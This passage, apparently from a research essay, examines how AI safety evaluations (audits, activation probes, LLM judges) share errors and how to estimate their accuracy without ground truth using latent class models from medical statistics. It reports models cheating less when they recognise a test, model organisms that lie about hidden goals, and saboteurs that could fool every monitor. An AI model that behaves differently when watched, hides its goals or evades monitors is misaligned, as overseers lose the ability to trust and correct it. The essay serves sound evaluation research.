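The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of that model's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator model with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that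 Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changed those choices.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. But if they hold, adding the line raises the chance of seeing no cheating in ten independent runs from under 2% to 48%. If none of the ten transcripts contains cheating, a probe that looks for deception in them would have nothing to detect either.

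Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied did worse in a safety test than in comparable real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models remarked that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their inputs, which called for the opposite response.

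In direct interventions, Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, whereas telling it the right or wrong objective raised or lowered that rate substantially. The line that peralice added mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark, so it may have worked by hinting at the objective. A bad model that guesses the objective correctly raises the miss rate, and a harmless model that guesses wrongly raises the false-alarm rate. Tests that invite the same wrong guess will therefore raise false alarms together. However, the tests only approximately matched real cases, and the sample was only six models.

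Other evidence points to smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation changed the answers little, if at all. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, wondering about a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in deployment.

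If evaluators could tell which transcripts involved awareness of being evaluated, they could estimate error rates separately with and without it, as in the table at the start. But the model's written reasoning is a poor guide to awareness. Donnelly and colleagues report that when the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, detection rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. Unprompted remarks about evaluation fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining.

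Internal methods aren't yet a reliable substitute. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes and two other families of tools for reading activations, using the § sign as the label. The best method in each family reached a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a probe built from simple contrasting pairs worked on benchmarks that weren't used to build it. The two results may be compatible, because a probe can distinguish benchmark prompts from other text without detecting whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test.

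### One grader for several evaluations

The same judge model may score a behavioural audit and also label a probe's training data or read the target model's reasoning for signs of trouble. A kind of bad behaviour that the judge fails to recognise can then pass all of these checks, so a bad model that has passed one check is more likely to pass the next. If the judge is too strict about a harmless habit, the checks are more likely to raise false alarms together.

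Using a different judge for each test helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% for random choice. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

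More accurate models shared more errors. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement, whereas having the same developer went with only 2.2. Switching from one strong judge to another company's may therefore give an evaluator less independence than expected. Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each provider as an answer key for the others. These judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever it matched their own.

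Adding more judges does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

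Some of this overlap occurs because certain wrong answers are tempting and certain questions are hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to remove both effects in an audit of 18 models from six families. They used 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, they took the failure rate of the other 16 on question $t$ as its difficulty $d_t$, and estimated from it how often each model in the pair should fail. Their first index averages the joint failures beyond what independence predicts:

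$$\text{BEI}(i,j)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-d_t)^w\,(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t}-p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t})$$

$Y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the expected failure probability, and $w$ sets how much extra weight easy questions get. Another index, CIG, measures how often the two models choose the same wrong option when both fail a question, beyond what that option's popularity among the other models would predict. Matches that were unlikely by chance count for more.

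The strongest link on both indices was between Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, but some models from different companies also had significant links, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5. Kuai and colleagues then had three models judge answers to 1,000 law and business questions. They compared each judge's precision, the share of the answers it approved that were correct, across the models it judged. Precision tended to be lower for models whose errors overlapped with the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems without multiple-choice options, the same indices gave 0.44 and 0.46. Precision had almost no relationship with ordinary correlation between failures (0.06 on the law and business questions) or with agreement when both models were wrong (−0.11).

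I would treat this result with caution. With $w=0$, which treats easy and hard questions alike, the correlation for BEI drops to 0.29, and to 0.03 on MATH-500. Target accuracy alone could also produce part of the effect, because a weak model gives a judge more wrong answers to approve. When Kuai and colleagues weighted the three judges' votes by accuracy, the panel's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.1%. Penalising shared errors as well raised it only to 88.2%.

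Their adjustment for difficulty is appropriate for testing whether two models are linked, but someone combining two safety tests should not adjust for it. A bad model that is hard for any method to detect causes both tests to miss, and the joint miss rate must include those misses even if the tests have nothing else in common. Correlations between errors on exam questions also don't give a value for $\rho_H$ between an audit and a probe, because the errors of an audit or a probe are mistakes about models.

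### Prompts from one narrow source

Two tests that use the same prompts can also both miss a problem simply because none of the prompts brings it out. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their eight model organisms to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It had this goal only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. For free-tier users, training kept the model close to its original behaviour. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, a probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the denials to free-tier users. An auditor who tested only the free tier would presumably have found no steering either. $P(\text{probe clean}\mid\text{audit clean},H)$ would then be close to 1, and the probe would add almost no information to the audit.

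Narrow prompts can also make a test look better than it is. In one benchmark that Donnelly and colleagues used, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the § sign with an AUC of 0.97. One of their probes reached 0.93 on this benchmark but 0.48 on conversations from real users. An evaluator who took the probe's error rates from the benchmark would give too much weight to a clean result elsewhere. A behavioural classifier tuned on the same prompts could fail in the same places.

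### Failures that only one method caught

Internal and behavioural methods sometimes catch different things. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two model organisms the same question about a hidden goal. Both denied having it, and one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart. A probe distinguished them with an AUC of 99.5%, even though its training data had consisted mainly of lies that can be detected from the text. This suggests that a probe isn't always limited to what its labellers could see.

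In two sets of simulated agent tasks, the best probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 is a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and both were set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. The probe alone must therefore have caught at least a quarter of the steps after sabotage began, but the difference doesn't show how often both missed the same step. On the hidden-goal organisms, a much simpler measure did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. It compared the probabilities that the model itself assigned to admitting and to denying a lie. The two measures could still have failed on different cases.

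*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compared a monitor based on internal features with a handwritten rule about sentence patterns on a simple grammatical task. The internal monitor's false-alarm rate doubled with each change in the type of prompt, while the rule raised no false alarms. Counting only the cases both flagged removed the false alarms without losing any true detections. But the researchers had tuned the rule to the sentence patterns used in the test, and they expect it to fail on unfamiliar ones. They say that requiring both monitors to flag a case helps when their false alarms differ, and that accepting a flag from either helps when their misses differ.

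No published study appears to have measured how the errors of probes correlate with those of behavioural tests across models with known dispositions. The comparisons above score each method separately or use models whose true dispositions are unknown. A study would need about 75 models with the disposition to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33 between the two methods' misses at the 5% significance level. It would also need harmless models to measure joint false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues had eight model organisms, with several different goals.

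## Estimating test accuracy when the truth is unknown

The likelihood ratios in the running example came from an invented table of error rates. For real tests, evaluators must find out how often each test is wrong. They cannot do this by comparing the test with a gold standard, a reference test whose answers are taken as true, because hidden dispositions have none. A model that conceals a disposition to sabotage will presumably deny it when asked, and a long record of good behaviour may only mean that the triggering circumstances have not come up.

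Treating an imperfect reference as perfect can badly distort the results. Joseph and Gyorkos (1996), in *Inferences for Likelihood Ratios in the Absence of a "Gold Standard"*, re-examine a study of a blood test for heart attacks in 773 patients. If every recorded diagnosis was correct, a positive blood test favours a heart attack by 1.58 to 1. If the diagnoses had miss and false-alarm rates of 5% each, the ratio rises to 2.39 to 1. The change is large because heart attacks were rare in this group. The records list 51, and a 5% false-alarm rate alone would produce about 38 of them. Hidden dispositions are presumably rare too, so a slightly faulty reference could make a good probe look poor.

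### The latent class model

A latent class model estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests without a reference test. It assumes that each case has a true state that nobody observes (the latent class), and that the test results depend on that state. In its standard form, it also assumes the tests are conditionally independent given the state. The analyst then looks for the prevalence and error rates that make the observed results most probable.

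Let $p$ be the prevalence, the share of cases that have the problem. Test $j$ has miss rate $m_j$ and false-alarm rate $f_j$, and its result $x_j$ is 1 for a flag and 0 for a clean result. With $R$ tests, the probability of a particular pattern of results is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_R)=p\prod_{j=1}^{R}(1-m_j)^{x_j}m_j^{1-x_j}+(1-p)\prod_{j=1}^{R}f_j^{x_j}(1-f_j)^{1-x_j}$$

The first term covers cases with the problem and the second covers cases without it. If $n_x$ cases show pattern $x$, the likelihood of the data is the product of $P(x)^{n_x}$ over all patterns.

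### Counting unknowns

Whether the data can determine the error rates depends first on how the number of unknowns compares with the number of independent quantities the data supply. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) uses this comparison to organise its review of the field. $R$ tests in one population have $2R+1$ unknowns: two error rates for each test and one prevalence. The tests have $2^R$ possible patterns of results, whose proportions must sum to 1, so the data supply $2^R-1$ independent proportions.

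| Design | Independent proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The running example shows what goes wrong with two tests. Suppose evaluators apply the audit and the probe to a very large number of models, 10% of which have the disposition. Both tests flag 6.05% of the models, the audit alone flags 5.45%, the probe alone flags 10.95%, and 77.55% come back clean on both. At least three accounts fit these proportions exactly:

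| Account | Prevalence | Audit misses | Audit false alarms | Probe misses | Probe false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rates | 10% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| The probe is perfect | 17% | 64% | 6.6% | 0% | 0% |
| The audit is perfect | 11.5% | 0% | 0% | 47% | 12.4% |

Testing more models would not show which of the three accounts is right, because all three predict the same results. Yet a clean audit favours safety by 3.2 to 1 under the first account and by only 1.5 to 1 under the second.

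Hui and Walter proposed a solution in 1980 and illustrated it with two tuberculosis skin tests given in two populations. If the populations differ in prevalence and each test has the same error rates in both, the results provide six proportions for estimating six unknowns. Suppose a second group of models has a prevalence of 50%, and the audit flags 37.5% of them while the probe flags 45%. If the probe were perfect, 45% of these models would have the disposition, and an audit with the error rates in the second row would flag about 20% of them. The evaluators observe 37.5%, so they can reject that explanation.

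The solution depends mainly on the assumption that the tests have the same error rates in both groups. For example, an evaluator might compare ordinary models with models whose training data included examples of sabotage. If the tests detect sabotage learned from those examples more easily than sabotage that arose in some other way, the miss rates differ between the groups and the solution is wrong.

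### Solving for three tests

With three tests and one population, the analyst can find the unknowns from how the results vary together. Define

$$J_j=1-m_j-f_j$$

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently the rate at which a test flags bad cases minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test whose results are independent of the true state. In the running example, J is 0.65 for the audit and 0.70 for the probe.

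Conditional independence means that any tendency of two tests to flag the same cases must come from the true state. The covariance of their results (the rate at which both flag, minus the product of their separate flag rates) is therefore

$$\operatorname{cov}(i,j)=p(1-p)\,J_iJ_j$$

For the audit and the probe this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.041. Three tests give three such equations, and combining them isolates each test:

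$$p(1-p)\,J_1^2=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(1,2)\,\operatorname{cov}(1,3)}{\operatorname{cov}(2,3)}$$

Separating $p$ from $J$ takes one more quantity. For each case, subtract each test's average flag rate from its result and multiply the three differences. The average of this product over all cases is

$$T=p(1-p)(1-2p)\,J_1J_2J_3$$

If every $J$ is positive, dividing $T$ by the square root of the product of the three covariances gives $(1-2p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which depends only on the prevalence $p$. Each test's false-alarm rate $f_j$ is then its overall flag rate minus $pJ_j$, and its miss rate is $1-J_j-f_j$.

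In data from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists independently read chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Readers 1, 2 and 3 flagged 88, 116 and 85 men. Readers 1 and 2 both flagged 46 men, readers 1 and 3 both flagged 53, readers 2 and 3 both flagged 45, and all three flagged 34. These seven counts give a prevalence of 5.4%, miss rates of 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, and false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. Walter and Irwig obtained the same figures by maximising the likelihood numerically.

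The estimates are imprecise despite the large sample, because only about 92 of the men had the condition. The standard errors of the three miss rates are 11, 17 and 12 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for reader 1's miss rate runs from under 2% to 45%, so a clean reading could favour health by as little as about 2 to 1 or by more than 60 to 1. The formula also becomes unstable if one of the tests is barely better than chance, because that test's covariances with the other two are then close to zero and the analyst divides by a number that is mostly sampling noise.

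### Which class is the bad one

Even when the counts match, two solutions fit the data. Reversing the sign of every $J$ and replacing $p$ with $1-p$ leaves all the covariances and $T$ unchanged. In the running example's second solution, 90% of models have the disposition, and the audit misses 95% of them and flags 70% of harmless models. Statisticians call this ambiguity label switching. They usually resolve it by assuming that each test is better than chance, which means that its $J$ is positive and its two error rates sum to less than 1.

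This assumption can fail for behavioural tests. A careful saboteur may behave better in an audit than a harmless but overeager model, in which case the audit's $J$ is negative. If the other two tests are sound, the analyst will notice, because the audit's covariances with both will be negative. If careful saboteurs fool all three tests this way, the covariances look normal and the analyst mistakes the harmless models for the bad ones.

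### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

The covariance formulas solve the case of three binary tests. For more tests, or results with several grades, analysts commonly use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) applied it to errors in patient records, including an example in which five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery. The algorithm exploits the fact that an analyst could easily count each test's errors given the true states, or work out each case's probable state given the error rates.

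On the X-ray data it works as follows.

1. Start with a guess. Walter and Irwig take the majority opinion as the truth, which gives a prevalence of 4.5% and a miss rate of 14.5% for reader 1.
2. Use Bayes' rule with these rates to calculate the probability that each man has the condition, given his three readings. This is the expectation step.
3. Recalculate the prevalence and the error rates, counting each man as a fraction of a case equal to his probability. This is the maximisation step.
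4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The first expectation step gives these probabilities:

| Readers who flagged the X-ray | Men | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | 0.03% |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | 10.7% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | 2.2% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | 10.4% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 90.3% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 98.0% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 90.1% |
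| All three | 34 | 99.97% |

A flag from reader 2 alone is weak evidence because reader 2 raises more false alarms. The probabilities add up to 79.7 men with the condition, and reader 1 gave a clean reading to 13.8 of them. This raises reader 1's estimated miss rate from 14.5% to 17.4%, and later rounds raise it to 23.5%. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", and each round either raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Stopping at the majority opinion would have put reader 1's miss rate nine points too low.

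### Priors on the error rates

Evaluators with only two tests can still estimate the tests' accuracy if they know something about the error rates beforehand. *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) studied 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal tested for *Strongyloides*, an intestinal parasite. Stool examinations were positive in 24.7% of them and blood tests in 77.2%. A panel of specialists gave a 95% range for each error rate. They expected stool examinations to detect between 5% and 45% of infections and to give false alarms in at most 10% of uninfected people, since a positive result requires someone to see the parasite under a microscope.

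Joseph and colleagues turned each range into a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. The prior for the stool examination's sensitivity has parameters 4.44 and 13.31, roughly equivalent to having tested 18 infected people and detected about 4. Their prior for the prevalence was flat, meaning that every value was equally probable.

They then used the Gibbs sampler, a simulation method that alternates between two steps much like those of EM. It first uses the current error rates and prevalence to draw at random how many people in each cell of the two-by-two table are truly infected. It then draws new error rates and a new prevalence from beta distributions updated with those numbers. After thousands of rounds, the draws show how probable each value is, given the data and the priors.

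The estimated prevalence was 76%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%. The data narrowed the range for the stool examination's sensitivity from 7%–47% to 22%–44%. The range for the blood test's specificity barely changed, from 31%–96% to 36%–95%, partly because only about 39 of the refugees were likely to be uninfected.

In their later paper, Joseph and Gyorkos calculated likelihood ratios from the same data. Two negative results favoured no infection by about 8 to 1, with an interval from about 3 to 20. With the same uncertainty about two clean results, the probability of $H$ in the running example could be anywhere between 0.6% and 3.2%.

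Because the data supply only three proportions for five unknowns, the answer always depends partly on the priors, however many cases the analyst adds. Only a prior could favour one of the three accounts of the audit and probe over the others. Joseph and Gyorkos recommend repeating the analysis with a range of reasonable priors. For an AI audit, a prior for the miss rate would probably come from model organisms, so any difference between their planted dispositions and natural ones would affect the final estimate.

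### Asking one judge many times

Evaluators can easily get many ratings from a language model judge by asking it the same question repeatedly. If the ratings were independent given the truth, three per item would be enough to estimate the judge's error rates. Zhang and Martinez (2025, since revised), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open-weight models, which judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference. Each model rated every item ten times with each of three prompt versions, and the study compared the resulting 52,500 judgements with human labels.

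The ratings were far from independent, because a judge that rates an item wrongly once tends to do so again. On the set in which about half the answers were correct, the correlation $\rho$ between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. $N$ ratings are equivalent to only $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so ten were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81.

Zhang and Martinez therefore give each item its own probability of acceptance. If $k$ of the $N$ ratings accept an answer, $p$ is the share of correct answers, $\varepsilon_0$ is the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and $\varepsilon_1$ is the rate at which it rejects correct ones, then

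$$k\sim(1-p)\,\text{BetaBin}\big(N,\varepsilon_0s,(1-\varepsilon_0)s\big)+p\,\text{BetaBin}\big(N,(1-\varepsilon_1)s,\varepsilon_1s\big),\qquad s=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

BetaBin is the beta-binomial distribution, which describes a count of successes when the chance of success itself varies from item to item.

They prove that when $J$ is positive and $\rho$ is known, three ratings per item still determine the other unknowns. If $\rho$ is unknown, four ratings are necessary but may not be enough. For example, a judge with $p$ = 50%, $\varepsilon_0$ = 15%, $\varepsilon_1$ = 10% and $\rho$ = 0.5 produces exactly the same counts from four ratings as one with $p$ = 25%, $\varepsilon_0$ = 38%, $\varepsilon_1$ = 5% and $\rho$ = 0.71. Five ratings are enough for almost every combination of values. If $\rho$ is 1, every repetition gives the same answer, so no number of ratings is enough.

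With the standard prompt on the balanced set, the sum of a judge's two error rates ranged from 9.4% to 90.8%. The worst judge, a model with 1 billion parameters, accepted 78.6% of wrong answers. The ordinary model, which assumes independence, underestimated this sum in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, and none of its 95% intervals for $\varepsilon_0$ contained the value calculated from human labels. On the balanced set, the beta-binomial model's intervals contained that value about 90% of the time, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, which reflects how little information the ratings provide. In simulations with $\rho$ at 0.75 and 0.9, the beta-binomial model also underestimated the total error rate, by about 10 and 19 points respectively.

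How well the method worked depended mainly on the judge's $J$:

| $J$ | Combinations | AUC for separating correct from wrong answers | Average error in estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 48% | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 70% | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 85% | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 96% | 2.7 points |

The lowest group includes seven combinations in which $J$ was zero or negative, all from a prompt that withheld the reference answer. In these combinations, the model ranked the answers worse than chance, as expected under label switching.

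Majority voting fails in two situations. If a judge is wrong more often than right about one class, a majority of its votes will usually be wrong about that class too. A majority vote from the smallest judge would approve most wrong answers. Voting also doesn't help when the judge repeats its mistakes. In a simulation with $\varepsilon_0$ at 15% and $\varepsilon_1$ at 10%, a majority of ten ratings classified 99.6% of items correctly when the ratings were independent. When $\rho$ was 0.9, it classified 86.5% correctly, the same as a single rating, and the beta-binomial model did no better.

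Where $J$ was about 0.16, adding human labels for 5% of the items cut the error in the estimated prevalence from 28.6 points to 3.0, although Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items in a way that made the result look better than it should. The labels did not improve the classification of individual items, because they add no information about an item that the judge cannot assess.

### Transcripts and models as cases

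In Zhang and Martinez's study, each case is a question with an answer. The closest equivalent in a safety evaluation is a transcript, and developers can generate as many of these as they like. A latent class analysis of transcripts could estimate how often a probe or a judge misclassifies one. In the running example, however, the error rates are over models, so each case must be a whole model, and more transcripts from the same model add no cases.

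Such an analysis requires a set of comparable models, such as model organisms and similar models without the planted behaviour. Planting sometimes fails, as it may have with the organism meant to underperform in mathematics. Evaluators could allow for this by treating the training record as a third imperfect test alongside the audit and the probe, which would give them seven proportions from which to estimate seven unknowns. But they would need far more models than anyone has built. Even if 50 models had the disposition and evaluators knew which ones, an observed miss rate of 30% would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and the error would be larger if they didn't know.

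### What the inferred class represents

The latent class is whatever makes the tests agree, which may differ from the property that the evaluators care about. Suppose that 20% of models enjoy playing villains, and that an audit, a probe and a reasoning monitor each flag 80% of these models and 5% of the others, independently within each group. Suppose also that playing villains has nothing to do with sabotage. The latent class model fits the data perfectly and gives every test a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. An evaluator who takes the class for a disposition to sabotage will conclude that each clean result favours safety by 4.75 to 1, when the true ratio is 1. No check of the model's fit can expose this mistake, because every statistical assumption holds. (Shared errors within a class cause a different problem, usually making tests look more accurate than they are.)

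Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) make the same distinction in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, which applies such a model to language-model judges. They describe the latent variable as the panel's underlying consensus and warn that judges may agree for the same wrong reason. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the majority vote of a 17-judge panel was wrong 23% of the time. They scored the risk of each decision without using labels, based on the panel's uncertainty, departures by individual judges from the pattern of the others and, where they had the data, sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Among the half of decisions with the lowest risk scores, 6.2% were still wrong.

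Other statistics that need no labels have a similar problem. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists and calculated KR-20, a standard measure of a test's internal consistency. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for error-free marks, although the judge had wrongly credited 10.4% of the points missing from the answers. In simulations with a fixed judge error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge itself requires either gold labels or a design that varies the judge or its instructions.

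Labelled cases can show how a latent class relates to the property of interest. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) infers a hidden state of high or low reliability as a model reasons. It describes a separate step that assigns each state a probability that the final answer is correct, rather than treating the state itself as the truth about the answer. For hidden dispositions, evaluators could compare how often planted saboteurs and matched harmless models fall into the class that the tests flag. If the two proportions are about equal, the tests' agreement reflects something other than sabotage.

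## Latent class models when tests share errors

A latent class model with three tests attributes all agreement between them to the true state. If two of the tests also make the same mistakes, the model treats the resulting agreement as accuracy.

Suppose evaluators have a large set of transcripts, half of them deceptive, and two behavioural judges and a probe classify each one. All three have miss and false-alarm rates of 20%, so Youden's $J$ is 0.6 for each. The probe's errors are independent of the judges', but the judges share errors, and their results have a covariance of 0.05 among deceptive transcripts and also among honest ones. As a result, 9% of the deceptive transcripts are missed by both judges (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.05), compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

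Across all transcripts, the covariance between the probe and either judge is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. Between the two judges it is 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. An analyst who assumes independence and applies the covariance formula for three tests gets

$$p(1-p)\,J_{\text{judge}}^2=\frac{0.14\times0.09}{0.09}=0.14,\qquad p(1-p)\,J_{\text{probe}}^2=\frac{0.09\times0.09}{0.14}=0.058$$

The estimated prevalence $p$ is correct at 0.5. The estimated $J$ is 0.75 for each judge and 0.48 for the probe, although all three tests are equally good.

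The probe's estimate is too low because the covariance between the judges is in the denominator of its formula. Under independence, a covariance of 0.14 would mean that both judges track the truth closely. The probe agrees with them less than an equally accurate probe would, so its estimated accuracy drops. The inferred class also shifts towards whatever the judges have in common, including their mistakes. When the probe is right and both judges are wrong, the model usually counts this as an error by the probe. If the judges always agreed, the model would estimate that both were perfect and that the probe had a $J$ of 0.36.

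The effect on individual verdicts is large. In 10.5% of transcripts, both judges return a clean result and the probe raises a flag. Of these transcripts, 34% are deceptive, but the fitted model estimates 5.6%. When all three tests are clean, the correct likelihood ratio is 31 to 1 in favour of honesty, but the fitted model gives 138 to 1. Multiplying the tests' correct likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent would give 64 to 1. The fitted model does worse because it overestimates the judges' accuracy and then also counts their agreement twice.

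The probe looks even worse when deception is rarer. If only 10% of the transcripts were deceptive, the judges' estimated $J$ would still be 0.75, but the probe's would fall to 0.29. The model would estimate the prevalence at 18% and the probe's miss rate at 50%.

### The bias in medical data

Medical statisticians have studied this bias for decades. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, cite Vacek (1985) among the papers showing that estimates of prevalence and accuracy are biased unless analysts allow for dependence. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, use formulas like the ones above to show that if two tests share errors, their estimated sensitivities are too high and their estimated false-alarm rates too low. Pepe and Janes note that Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997)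 had found the same in simulations, reported in *Effects of Dependent Errors in the Assessment of Diagnostic-Test Performance*.

Pepe and Janes also had data from 666 subjects who took three tests for hearing impairment and whose true condition was known. The true prevalence was 42%, but the latent class model estimated 54%. The true values of $J$ were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.21, but the model's estimates, calculated from the frequencies Pepe and Janes report, were about 0.71, 0.63 and 0.59. All three tests looked far better than they were because the dependence among them was positive. The model's rule was to classify anyone with at least two positive results as impaired, which gave a false-alarm rate of 42% and a miss rate of 30%.

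They conclude that the estimates have no clinically relevant interpretation unless conditional independence holds, and they caution against latent class analysis in general. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), however, considers tests that respond to some further characteristic of the patients, and finds that ignoring this characteristic generally causes little bias when its effect is moderate. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, finds bias and poor coverage when analysts wrongly assume independence, but finds that this is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. The bias can be severe, as in the hearing data, though the simulations suggest that it often isn't. An analyst with only the test results cannot tell which case applies.

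### Different accounts of the same data

With three tests, even unlimited data cannot reveal whether the independence assumption is true. In the example, the independence model reproduces the frequency of every pattern of results exactly. So do models that assume different amounts of shared error between the judges:

| Covariance assumed between the judges | $J$ of each judge | $J$ of the probe | Deceptive share when only the probe flags |
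|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 5.6% |
| 0.05 (the true value) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 34% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 86% |

An evaluator who trusted the first row would probably dismiss the probe's flag, while one who trusted the last would treat the transcript as probably deceptive.

A fourth test does not always help. Suppose the evaluators add a second probe with error rates of 20% and independent errors. Four tests give 15 independent proportions, and a model in which one pair shares errors has only 11 unknowns, but two such models still fit exactly. In the true model, the judges share errors and every test has a $J$ of 0.6. In the other, the probes share errors with a covariance of 0.032, the judges have a $J$ of 0.75, and the probes have a $J$ of 0.48. Both models fit exactly only because the prevalence is 50%. At other prevalences they predict different patterns of results, although a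 small sample may not be enough to tell them apart.

Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that such ambiguity is common. Two models of the dependence can fit equally well yet give different sensitivities and specificities. In Pepe and Janes's summary of the result, it is typically impossible to distinguish one form of dependence from another. In the published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they say that analysts must justify their assumptions partly from a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the test results arise. For AI evaluations, the equivalent would be a clear definition of deception and knowledge of how the judges and probes work.

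### Modelling the dependence

The simplest repair adds a covariance for each pair of tests that may share errors. Dendukuri and Joseph take this formulation from Vacek. Among cases with the problem, the probability that both tests miss becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}\mid H)=m_1m_2+c_H,\qquad 0\le c_H\le\min(1-m_1,\,1-m_2)-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$$

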